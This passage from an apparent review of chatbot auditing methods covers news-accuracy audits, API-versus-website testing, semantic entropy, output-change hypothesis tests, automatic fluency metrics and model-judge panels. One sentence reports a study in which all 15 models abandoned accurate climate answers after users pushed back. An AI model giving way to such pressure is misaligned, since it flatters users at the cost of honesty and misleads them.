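A query audit can score relevance and clarity separately. Which?, a British consumer organisation, marked answers from five chatbots out of 20 on each of five criteria: accuracy, honesty, relevance and usefulness, clarity and context, and ethical responsibility. It found that the chatbots were generally good at presenting information in a neat, digestible form. When the marks are added together, however, an answer with none for accuracy could still score 80 out of 100.

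### Same-day news in six languages

Suzgun and colleagues used a stricter definition of a correct answer and many more questions. From 9 to 22 February 2026, they collected the top 15 articles each day from six BBC services: US and Canada, Arabic, Afrique (in French), Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 multiple-choice questions a day for each service, 2,100 in all. Each question had five options, and the wrong options included figures close to the correct figure and quotes from the wrong person. Six models answered every question with their own search tools switched on.

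Four of the models scored above 90%:

| Model | Accuracy on multiple choice |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% |

People who ask a chatbot about the news don't usually supply five possible answers. Suzgun and colleagues therefore repeated the test on one day in April without the options, which gave them 850 pairs of answers. Accuracy was 86.9% with the options and about 70% without them. The weakest model, GPT-4o mini, lost 22 percentage points and Gemini 3 Pro lost 11, but the ranking of the models did not change.

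Three language models graded the free-form answers, and all three agreed on 95% of them. Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't replace human review, and they plan to have people grade a small sample.

#### Fluent but wrong answers in Hindi

Accuracy was 79% on the Hindi questions and between 89% and 91% for each of the other five services. Every model did worst in Hindi. The models wrote fluent Hindi and reasoned competently in it, so their command of the language doesn't explain the lower accuracy, and an audit of fluency alone would have missed it.

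The errors usually began with the search. A BBC Hindi article reported that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant seafarers, but the search tools returned English pages that gave 10–12%, and the models answered from those. For Hindi questions, the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The gap may also have widened because Suzgun and colleagues sent all the questions from servers in the United States, where a search may favour English pages, and because BBC Hindi carries more of the local, transport and education stories on which the models did worse in every language.

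The seafarers example also shows that "accuracy" in this study means agreement with the answer key, which came from the BBC article. A model that faithfully repeated another source's figure was marked wrong even if that figure was defensible. In SummEval's terms, the test measures consistency with an article that the model may never have seen. Suzgun and colleagues admit that some keys were debatable. One article gave the length of the India–Bangladesh border as 2,500 miles, while the usual figure is 4,096 kilometres, or about 2,545 miles. The two figures matched different answer options, and the researchers scored the question according to the article.

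#### Searches and citations

Problems with retrieval, the step in which the product searches for information, accounted for 71.5% of the 1,497 errors. In 38.8% of the errors the product found nothing relevant enough, and in 32.7% it found a source on the right topic with different details. Only 3.3% of the errors came from misreading a correct source. In another 9.2%, the model found the right information but replied in a form that the scoring program could not use.

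These shares are approximate because three language models sorted the errors into categories, and all three agreed on only 54.5% of them. Even so, the shares suggest that a company could reduce errors more by improving its search tool than by improving the model's reasoning. An audit of the model without search would have missed most of these failures.

Readers cannot tell which answers to trust by whether they include links. GPT-5 cited a source in 97.8% of its answers but ranked fifth of six models for accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 84.7% of its answers, and ranked third. The rank correlation between citation rate and accuracy was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. With only six models, a correlation would need to be about 0.89 to be significant, so the study cannot rule out a moderate relationship.

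### Questions with a false premise

The questions in most benchmarks contain no factual errors, but people misremember names and confuse events. To test how chatbots handle such mistakes, Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in real news stories and asked about the altered versions. They added a sixth answer option, "Insufficient information to answer".

One question asked who the six survivors of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe were. One option, six friends and three mountain guides, repeated the BBC article's description of the nine people who died. A model that matched the wording to the article without checking the question would choose that option, even though it lists nine people.

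Four models each answered 100 English questions of this kind. The table compares the results with the models' scores on the original 2,100 questions:

| Model | Ordinary questions answered correctly | False-premise questions answered correctly | False premises noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 19% | 36% |

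Random guessing would have scored about 17%, so GPT-5 did hardly better than chance. It accepted the false detail in 64% of the questions.

Pointing out a false premise and choosing the right answer were partly separate skills. Grok 4 often chose the right answer without pointing out the false premise. Claude 4.5 Sonnet pointed out more false premises but often still chose a wrong answer. The scoring counts that as a failure, although in an ordinary conversation a warning about the question might be more useful than a correct multiple-choice answer.

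Suzgun and colleagues call this test a suggestive probe and don't claim that it estimates how often users are misled. They designed the mistakes to be hard to spot, and the developers have released newer models since. A chatbot can also reject a true premise. When two of the EBU's broadcasters asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, it denied that this had happened and suggested the user might have been thinking of a film. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. A model that doubted everything would score well on an audit that used only false premises, so an audit also needs some premises that are surprising but true.

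People also argue with chatbots after the first answer. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) reports on research backed by UNESCO and University College London, in which all 15 models abandoned accurate answers about the climate after users challenged them. Auditors who ask only one question per conversation will miss this weakness.

### Full Fact's daily questions

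The EBU and Suzgun studies recorded how chatbots performed over a few weeks. Full Fact designed its benchmark to track changes over a longer period. For the first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), Full Fact's fact-checkers and data scientists asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* puts the number of models at five. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

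Full Fact's team graded the answers by hand on five criteria:

- Factuality is whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
- Transparency is whether the chatbot cites good sources, admits uncertainty and separates fact from opinion.
- Timeliness is whether the information is current.
- Consistency is whether the chatbot gives materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings. This differs from consistency in SummEval, which means agreement with a source.
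- Civic responsibility is whether information on democratic questions is balanced and avoids amplifying misinformation.

The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive ones. Their most serious weakness was that they sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure, which matters most when people ask about their rights or benefits.

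Several models also gave a single answer to questions on which the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The Open Data Institute gave an example of the same kind of error, involving a maternity grant that isn't available in Scotland. Such an answer is accurate only for some readers, so a grader has to decide whether leaving out the exception makes it wrong. Full Fact treated these exceptions as necessary for accuracy.

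The models also differed in how openly they attributed claims to sources. In a few cases they clearly failed on consistency, and one model abandoned a coherent answer. This appears to be a failure of coherence as well, but neither Full Fact nor the EBU has a separate criterion for coherence.

Twenty-two questions are too few to represent everything people ask, so the benchmark is better at detecting change than at estimating a general error rate. If a chatbot is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday, the result of a one-day audit depends on which day it is held.

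### The programming interface and the chat window

Many audits described as tests of chatbots use an application programming interface (API) instead of the chat window. An API lets a computer program send prompts to a model and receive its replies. This makes it practical to ask thousands of questions, but the API may leave out instructions and filters that the consumer product has. Suzgun and colleagues also used APIs, with each company's search tool switched on, so their results include web search but may differ from what people see on the companies' websites.

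OpenAI and Google both raised this objection to an earlier trial in which Full Fact found 39 major errors in five months. OpenAI said that testing through the API did not reproduce the typical ChatGPT experience, and that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves. Google said the trial used out-of-date Gemini models through a developer channel and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them.

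Google's retest took place after Full Fact had contacted the company, when fact-checks of the claims were already online. Full Fact had found that some models gave corrected answers once its articles appeared. The retest therefore can't show whether the website did better because it is a better product or because the answers had become easier to find. To find out, an auditor would have to ask both versions the same questions at the same time.

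In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) compared replies from the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.3 Instant, through the API and through the ChatGPT website without logging in. They used 401 multiple-choice prompts from BBQ, which tests for social bias, and SafetyBench, which tests knowledge of safety. They sent each prompt through both routes, three times with web search and three times without, and collected all 4,812 replies within a week.

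| Benchmark | Web search | API accuracy | ChatGPT website accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Off | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ | On | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench | Off | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench | On | 80.6% | 84.4% |

The website was slightly less accurate than the API in three of the four comparisons and more accurate in the other, so an auditor could not correct for the difference by subtracting a fixed amount from the API score. Search lowered accuracy in every case but greatly raised it on Suzgun and colleagues' news questions, probably because a question about today's news requires a search and one that already contains the relevant facts does not.

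Some of the variation was due to chance, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Encarnación and colleagues found that, on BBQ without search, two API replies to the same prompt disagreed 8.9% of the time and two website replies 10% of the time. An API reply and a website reply disagreed 13% of the time, so the choice of interface also made a difference.

The API's and website's replies differed much more in their text than in their accuracy. Without search, 39% of the API's SafetyBench replies contained only the chosen option, compared with 1.5% of the website's. When both versions could search, only 4% of the web pages cited for a typical prompt appeared in both sets of replies. An API test can give a rough idea of a product's accuracy on questions like these, but it is a poor guide to the sources and explanations that people see. An auditor who wants to judge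 fluency, coherence or relevance should collect the text from the product itself.

The study covers one company's model and two benchmarks, so the gap may be larger or smaller for other models or benchmarks. Encarnación and colleagues also used a logged-out session, which leaves out the saved preferences and earlier chats that may affect the answers a regular user gets.

### Objections to query audits

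Critics can argue that auditors get the result they want by choosing the questions. In the EBU study, journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 48% of the answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A list with more questions like the second would have produced a much lower overall rate. Audits of election information have the same problem, and a larger sample of answers does not solve it.

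The EBU defends its questions on the grounds that audiences had asked them and every broadcaster used the same 30. This makes the comparison between assistants fairer, but the 45% is still not an estimate for all news questions. Suzgun and colleagues argue that their choice of source favoured the chatbots, because BBC stories are prominent on the web and other outlets' stories would probably be harder to find. Full Fact published its questions and reference answers with its report, so readers can judge the selection.

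Another objection is that the product may have changed by the time the audit appears. Suzgun and colleagues accept that their results are a snapshot, and that a company can alter its search tool or filters without changing the model's name. A similar audit that the BBC ran in December 2024 gives some evidence of how quickly products improve. Between the two rounds, the share of its answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. The share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance. The comparison is also imperfect because the BBC used paid versions of three of the assistants in the first round and free versions of all four in the second.

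According to The Sofia Globe's *Study*, the EBU and its members want independent monitoring to continue and are looking for ways to run the research on a rolling basis. Full Fact plans further reports over the next year. Repeated audits can show whether a fault persists after the companies have had time to correct it, although older results will still be out of date.

The EBU study also relied on journalists to grade how chatbots used their own organisations' work. Broadcasters have an interest in the result. The EBU warns that AI assistants may be drawing readers away from publishers, and it wants publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their material. Sharing the grading among 22 organisations limits any one newsroom's influence, but all 22 are public broadcasters with similar interests.

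The EBU's best reply is the evidence it published, which includes many of the disputed answers with the graders' comments and, in some cases, the links the assistants had cited. Readers can check some of the grades against simple facts, such as who was pope in May 2025, but other grades depend more on professional standards. ChatGPT wrote that police had reopened a murder investigation after a man's exoneration, but the BBC article said the new investigation had begun during his appeal. The BBC's grader called this "materially unfair to Merseyside Police" and said it would lead to an editorial complaint, though many readers would have considered the error minor.

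Fact-checkers defend such strictness by saying that they already apply it to people. In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, Full Fact promises to hold models to the editorial standards it uses for public figures and the media. Suzgun and colleagues reduced the conflict of interest differently, by giving credit for a correct answer whatever source the chatbot had used, so a model gained nothing by citing the BBC. But the answer key still came from the BBC's reporting, and a chatbot that relied on a better source could lose marks for it.

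## The view that repeated questioning exposes unreliable answers

Benchmarks and query audits both require someone to have found the right answer, which nobody has done for many of the questions people ask chatbots. Supporters of repeated questioning, which needs only black-box access, argue that an auditor can still expose unreliable answers by asking the same question again. If a chatbot gives three different years for the same event, the auditor can tell that at least two are wrong without knowing the correct year.

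The argument relies on the randomness in how a language model writes. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) compares two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", the word "footballer" has a high probability because the training text probably mentions him often, so repeated draws agree. After "John Smith is a", the probability is spread over many professions, so the draws differ. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. Near 0 the model almost always gives its most likely reply, while at 1 the draws follow the model's own probabilities.

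Full Fact staff did a simple version of this by hand, asking chatbots the same questions every day. Other researchers have automated the questioning, the comparison or both.

### Several wordings of one question

Amirizaniani, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMAuditor*, vary the wording of the question and use people to check the new wordings:

1. One language model writes five new versions of each question, following a prompt template.
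2. Two people rate a sample of the new versions. A version is relevant if it keeps the intent of the original and would have a similar correct answer. A set of five is diverse if it contains no near-duplicates.
3. The researchers revise the rating instructions until the two raters agree well enough, and then revise the template until enough of its questions pass.
4. A different model, the one under audit, answers all five versions.
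5. The auditor compares the answers. Different answers to equivalent questions suggest that the model is unreliable on the subject.

In this method, people check the template rather than every question it produces. In each of three rounds, raters saw 50 new versions of ten questions. The share they rated as having high or medium relevance rose from 53% to 62% and then 78%. Amirizaniani and colleagues accepted the last template, although it fell short of their 80% target.

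The remaining questions can cause false alarms. The template turned "Which major cities get more international arrivals than Paris?" into a question about popular tourist destinations in Europe apart from Paris. A model could answer both correctly and name different cities.

Amirizaniani and colleagues tried the method on three older models with TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions, many of which invite a common misconception. A classifier trained to recognise false answers graded each reply, and a question failed if any of its five replies was graded false. GPT-3.5-turbo failed 278 questions, although the classifier rated 91% of its replies as true. Under this rule, about 38% of the questions would fail if each reply had an independent 9% chance of being false. The study offers a way to produce new wordings, but it didn't count disagreements between the answers, so it doesn't test whether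 they predict errors.

### Checking a text against other samples

SelfCheckGPT keeps the wording fixed and relies on random variation. Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of comparing the samples, and the most accurate works as follows:

1. The auditor asks for a text once, at temperature 0. This is the text under test.
2. The auditor sends the same prompt 20 more times at temperature 1.
3. A language model compares each sentence of the first text with each of the 20 samples and answers yes or no to the question "Is the sentence supported by the context above?"
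4. A yes counts as 0, a no as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The sentence's score is the average.

If six samples support a sentence and 14 do not, its score is 0.7, which suggests that the model may have invented the content.

Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT on 238 Wikipedia-style articles written by GPT-3, an OpenAI model that was then state of the art. Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The researchers scored each detection method out of 100 on how well it caught the false sentences without flagging true ones. Random guessing would have scored 73, and SelfCheckGPT scored 93. The best method based on GPT-3's own token probabilities, which requires grey-box access, scored 88.

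Checking against outside evidence still worked better. SelfCheckGPT's scores for whole articles had a correlation of 0.78 with the human ratings. The correlation rose to 0.86 when the checking model compared the sentences with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of the samples.

One weakness is that a sample may fail to support a sentence because it covers something else. A true but minor detail that appears in only one of 21 biographies gets the same score as an invented one.

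### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, address this by looking only for what they call confabulations, claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that asking the model again may produce a different answer. In one example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D.

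The method has three steps:

1. Draw several answers to the same question. The main experiments used ten.
2. Put answers with the same meaning into one group. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread.

In the version for black-box access, the formula is:

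SE = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. If ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1, the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The three terms are about 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, so the entropy is about 0.80 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| How ten answers divide by meaning | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| All ten the same | 0 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.69 |
| 7, 2 and 1 | 0.80 |
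| All ten different | 2.30 |

Ten identical answers score 0 whether they are right or wrong. The score also doesn't measure the error rate. An even split between two contradictory answers scores lower than the 7–2–1 split, although at least half of the answers in the even split must be wrong. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, divides the entropy by its maximum for the number of answers to put scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The 7–2–1 split then scores 0.35.

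Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, including trivia, biology and school mathematics. They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer would have a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A useless method scores 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, while entropy calculated from the exact words and a classifier that used the model's internal activations both averaged 0.69. The models tested are now several generations old.

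To test longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 claims, 45 of which were false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Averaging the entropy across the six questions detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

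### Deciding which answers mean the same

Variation in phrasing is harmless. When asked which sector of construction includes refineries and power stations, Llama 2 gave the same answer, the industrial sector, in several different sentences. A method that compared exact words treated this as uncertainty, but semantic entropy grouped the sentences together because they had the same meaning. When asked what a protein called STARD10 does, the model gave a different function each time, and both methods flagged this variation in meaning.

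Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, regardless of phrasing, so it cannot measure fluency. Ten sentences with the same meaning score 0 whether they are clumsy or fluent. An irrelevant answer also scores 0 if the model repeats it every time.

Answers that differ only in their level of detail are harder to classify. Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers said 1998 while others said 1 October 1998. The full date implies the year, but the year does not imply the full date, so the strict rule put them in different groups and flagged a confabulation. If five of ten answers gave the date and five gave only the year, the entropy would be 0.69 under the strict rule and 0 under a rule that accepted either level of detail. Most people asking the question would probably not care about the difference, but a lawyer checking a deadline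 might.

Researchers therefore have to decide how much answers can differ and still count as the same, and they have done this in several ways. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to group single-sentence answers, after comparing its decisions with those of human raters. For the biographies, they used a smaller model and a looser rule, under which two answers matched if one implied the other and neither contradicted the other. They also gave a question the maximum uncertainty if more than half of GPT-4's answers contained words such as "unknown" or "unclear", so ten admissions of ignorance would get the same score as ten conflicting guesses.

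The choice is harder in languages that the grouping software handles less well. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) describes a version that converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and groups answers whose embeddings have a similarity above 0.75. The researchers chose that threshold after native speakers evaluated the results. A lower threshold would merge more answers and make the model look more certain.

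### Newer tests and cheaper versions

Repeated questioning takes more computation than asking once, because every answer has to be generated and compared with others. According to *SENECA* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate entropy from small samples, researchers typically use only about ten answers for this reason. The method in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) keeps generating answers until the estimate is precise enough, so easy questions can need fewer.

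McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that entropy calculated from a small sample, such as ten answers, is usually too low because the sample misses some of the meanings the model could have produced. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the few they have seen, and one of their corrections uses the number of species seen only once. In the 7–2–1 example, one answer in ten is the only one of its kind, so the correction treats the sample as covering about 90% of what the model would say and raises the entropy from 0.80 to about 1.00.

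McCabe and colleagues tested this correction and their own refinement of it on five open models, including Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. Their refinement came closer to the entropy calculated from 100 answers. They also tried to identify wrong answers by estimating how many different meanings a model could produce, and this worked at least as well as most of the more complicated methods. But when all ten answers are identical, no meaning appears only once, so the ecologists' correction leaves the entropy at 0.

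Repeated questioning has also exposed unreliable answers from some newer, smaller models. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a multiple-choice question to which a small model answered "D" with almost complete certainty, according to its token probabilities. But five separate samples gave D, A, B, D and C. Their entropy was 1.92 bits (1.33 nats), high enough for the system to pass the question to a larger model, which correctly answered B. Repeated questioning, which an outsider can do, detected uncertainty that the token probabilities did not show.

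Answers can vary and still be correct. One of McCabe and colleagues' test sets contains questions with up to 722 acceptable answers. If a model named a different correct example each time, its answers would have high entropy but no mistakes. The method works best on questions with one right answer, so an auditor has to know which questions those are.

### Testing whether a change affected the outputs

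Auditors may also want to know whether a system's answers have changed, for example after a company has updated its model. Comparing one old reply with one new reply is unreliable because two replies to the same prompt can differ by chance. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, treat this as a hypothesis test. The starting assumption is that the change had no effect. The test has four steps:

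1. Collect the same number of replies before and after the change, which can be a new wording, an added instruction or a different model.
2. Convert the replies into embeddings. Measure how similar the old replies are to one another, and how similar they are to the new ones.
3. Calculate the gap between these two sets of similarities. This is the effect size.
4. Mix all the replies together, divide them at random into two equal sets and calculate the gap again. Repeat this many times.

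If the change had no effect, the real division should look like any of the random ones. The p-value is (1 + the number of random divisions with a gap at least as large as the real division's) / (1 + the number of random divisions). If 19 of 999 random divisions have a gap that large, the p-value is 20/1,000, or 0.02. The auditor can reshuffle the replies as often as necessary without sending more prompts.

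Rauba and colleagues asked nine models a medical question and then added an instruction to act as a particular kind of person. They expected medical roles, such as doctor or nurse, to make little difference and non-medical roles, such as comedian or child, to change the replies. None of the four medical roles had a significant effect on GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, while two of the four non-medical roles had one on GPT-4 and three had one on GPT-3.5. Google's Gemma 2 showed the opposite pattern, with significant changes for three medical roles and no non-medical ones.

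The test can also compare models. With GPT-4 as the reference, only two of the other models gave significantly different replies. A non-significant result doesn't prove that two systems behave alike, because the sample may be too small or the embeddings may miss the difference.

The result also depends on which embedding model and which formula for the gap the auditor uses. The instruction to act as a doctor had no significant effect with the embedding model that Rauba and colleagues used for most of their experiments, but it had a highly significant effect with each of three others. Changing the formula also reversed the result in some cases. Rauba and colleagues point out that roles such as child and comedian had the largest effects with every embedding model they used, which supports the ranking of the roles. An auditor who wants a yes-or-no verdict should choose the embedding model and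 formula before seeing the results.

Auditors who test many changes also need a stricter threshold. Twenty independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Rauba and colleagues suggest dividing the threshold by the number of tests.

A significant result shows that the outputs changed, but not whether they improved. To judge that, the auditor has to decide in advance which changes to the input should affect the output. In another experiment, Rauba and colleagues asked for advice on heart disease and altered the patient's details. The advice should stay the same if only the name changes, but it may need to change with the patient's cholesterol level, so a model that gave everyone identical advice would be stable but of little use.

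### Stable answers can be wrong

The main objection to repeated questioning is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. A model trained on text that wrongly attributes the phases of the Moon to the Earth's shadow may repeat this error in ten answers out of ten. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method cannot detect such consistent errors, including misconceptions learned from the training data.

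*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy achieved an AUROC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, not far above chance. Wrong answers varied slightly more than right ones, but the models stated most misconceptions consistently. *Semantic Energy* (2025) found that in some datasets, nearly half of the answers a model repeated with the same meaning were wrong.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied self-consistent errors, which it defined as cases where a model's most likely answer was wrong and 15 further samples all had the same meaning. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. This drop follows almost directly from the definition, because answers that never vary in meaning get the lowest possible entropy and so look at least as reliable as correct ones.

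The problem may grow as models improve. Tan and colleagues compared nine sizes of model from the Qwen and Llama families. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between repeated answers, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 30 wrong, and that 15 of the wrong answers and 60 of the right ones stay the same when the questions are repeated. Of the 25 answers that vary, 15 are wrong, so variation raises the auditor's estimate of the risk of error from 30% to 60%. Of the 75 stable answers, 15 are wrong, so stability lowers the estimate only to 20%. If a better model makes the same 15 stable errors but only five that vary, repeated questioning can flag only a quarter of its errors, compared with half for the first model.

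Asking a second model can help. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. That figure is for one pair of models and may be higher for others. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) cites several studies in which leading models often made highly correlated mistakes. If two models learned the same misconception from the same websites, they will agree, and the auditor will need outside evidence to find the error.

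Mancoridis and Hitzig also found that more consistent models are not necessarily safer. They measured a different kind of consistency, namely whether a model later agrees that its own output meets the specification it was given. Across ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, those that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of a set of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' scores on a medical benchmark. Within a single model, however, consistency on a medical concept did not predict how often it made mistakes about that concept. With only ten models, the study cannot establish that consistency causes mistakes, but it gives auditors a reason not to choose between models on consistency alone.

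## The view that software can score fluency, coherence and relevance

Nobody can write an answer key for fluency, coherence or relevance, because good answers can take too many forms to list. Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't help either, because semantic entropy doesn't measure how well the answers read. People can rate these qualities, but slowly. SummEval used eight raters per summary, and each gave four scores, so its 1,600 short summaries required 51,200 scores.

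Developers of automatic metrics argue that software should do most of the scoring of fluency, coherence and relevance. A program can score every output instead of a sample, and it applies the same rule to each one, while human raters tire and differ from one another. If the program is open, anyone can download the same version and repeat the audit.

### Early formulas

Perplexity was an early stand-in for fluency. It measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict:

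perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model assigned to token *i* given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4. Ungrammatical sentences tend to raise perplexity because they are hard to predict. Original writing also raises it, and repetition lowers it.

In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tested perplexity, which measures how hard text is to predict, as a measure of fluency. They used text from models steered towards topics such as carrots or socks. One model repeated "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot", which is easy to predict but not fluent. Another produced the fluent but unusual phrase "the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer". Across 48 combinations of model and method, perplexity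 had a rank correlation of 0 with fluency scores from a model judge.

A simpler measure, the type-token ratio, did much better, with a correlation of 0.81 with the same scores. It is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The carrot sentence has six different words out of ten, a ratio of 0.6, and writing it twice lowers the ratio to 0.3. The measure worked because repetition was a common fault in these texts. It would not detect a mistake such as "we sees", which has as many different words as the correct version.

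To score relevance, researchers compared the output with a human-written reference text. ROUGE, a family of measures for summaries, counts the words or word pairs that the two texts share. If the reference is "The council rejected the plan on Monday", ROUGE can count the word "council" or the pair "rejected the" when it also appears in the output.

| Output | Reference words matched | Reference word pairs matched | Meaning |
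|---|---|---|---|
| "The council approved the plan on Monday" | 6 of 7 | 4 of 6 | Opposite |
| "Councillors voted the proposal down at the start of the week" | 2 of 7 | 0 of 6 | Same |

The faithful paraphrase shares only two instances of "the" with the reference. More references reduce the problem, and SummEval provides 11 for each article, but no set of references covers every good wording.

Later measures such as BERTScore compare embeddings instead of words, so they can detect that "plan" and "proposal" are close in meaning. But "approved" and "rejected" may also have similar embeddings, because they appear in similar sentences. Embeddings can also be used to compare an output with the prompt when there is no reference. In Macocco and colleagues' experiments, this similarity correlated at 0.83 with a model judge's scores for following instructions. However, an output can resemble the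 prompt without following it. One model, told to "Tell a secret", replied that it had no secrets to share.

Entity-based measures of coherence check whether neighbouring sentences mention the same people or things. A simple version would miss the fault in the reply that explained the Moon's phases with its sentences in the wrong order. Two of the reply's three neighbouring pairs share a noun, "half" in one and "Earth" in the other. If an editor corrected the order, two of the three pairs would still share a noun, so the score would stay the same. Fuller versions also record whether each noun is a subject or an object, but this does not show whether the cause comes before the conclusion.

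### How a model judge works

A model judge is a language model prompted to grade another model's output. It needs no reference text, and it can apply a written definition of each quality. *G-Eval* (2023) introduced a procedure that many later studies follow. Haldar and colleagues used a version of it to score the SummEval summaries:

1. The auditor writes a prompt that introduces the task and defines one quality. Haldar and colleagues copied the definitions that SummEval's human raters had received.
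2. The auditor adds a rubric, a description of what each score means. For coherence, a 5 means that the sentences flow naturally and build a unified body of information. A 3 means noticeable gaps in logic or abrupt transitions at one or two points, and a 1 means a heap of unrelated fragments.
3. The prompt lists the steps to follow, such as finding the article's main points and checking whether the summary presents them in a logical order. In G-Eval, the model writes these steps itself.
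4. The auditor inserts the article and the summary. For fluency, Haldar and colleagues left out the article because only the summary's sentences matter.
5. The prompt ends with an unfinished form, such as "Coherence:", and the model fills in a number.

G-Eval averages all the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gives it, rather than recording a single score. If the judge gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to the scores 3, 4 and 5, the result is 3 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.3 = 4.1. If the probabilities for another summary are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the result is 3.7. The most likely score is 4 for both summaries, so recording only that score would miss the difference between them.

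The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* notes that G-Eval requires the judge's token probabilities. The auditor needs this grey-box access only to the judge, not to the system under audit. An auditor with black-box access to a chatbot can therefore collect its replies and score them with an open model.

A separate prompt for each quality makes the scores easier to interpret. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 mini to give a single "fluency" score from 0 to 4 for linguistic quality, coherence and readability. A low score could mean bad grammar or well-formed sentences in a confusing order.

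### Comparing two outputs

An auditor can also show the judge two outputs and ask which is better. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that strong model judges agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) concluded that judges are better at comparing outputs than at giving them absolute scores.

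Pairwise comparisons suit an auditor who has to rank systems. They are less useful for estimating how often a system fails, because the better of two outputs may still be poor. They also take more work. Scoring ten systems' replies to one question separately takes ten judgements, while comparing every pair takes 45, or 90 if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

### Panels of judges

A panel, or jury, combines the verdicts of several models. According to *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a jury has three or more judges and takes a majority vote or an average. The paper cites a study of medical tasks by Suhana Bedi and colleagues, in which a jury of three models agreed with clinicians more than clinicians agreed with each other. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposed panels of smaller models from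 different families. According to *LLM-FACETS* (2026), which describes a set of evaluation tools, such a panel outperformed a single large judge at as little as a seventh of the cost.

Adding judges helps less when they make the same mistakes, as models often do. By a standard formula, *k* judges whose errors have a pairwise correlation of *r* are equivalent to *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent votes. With a correlation of 0.5, 32 judges are equivalent to about 1.9 votes, and the total stays below two however many judges are added.

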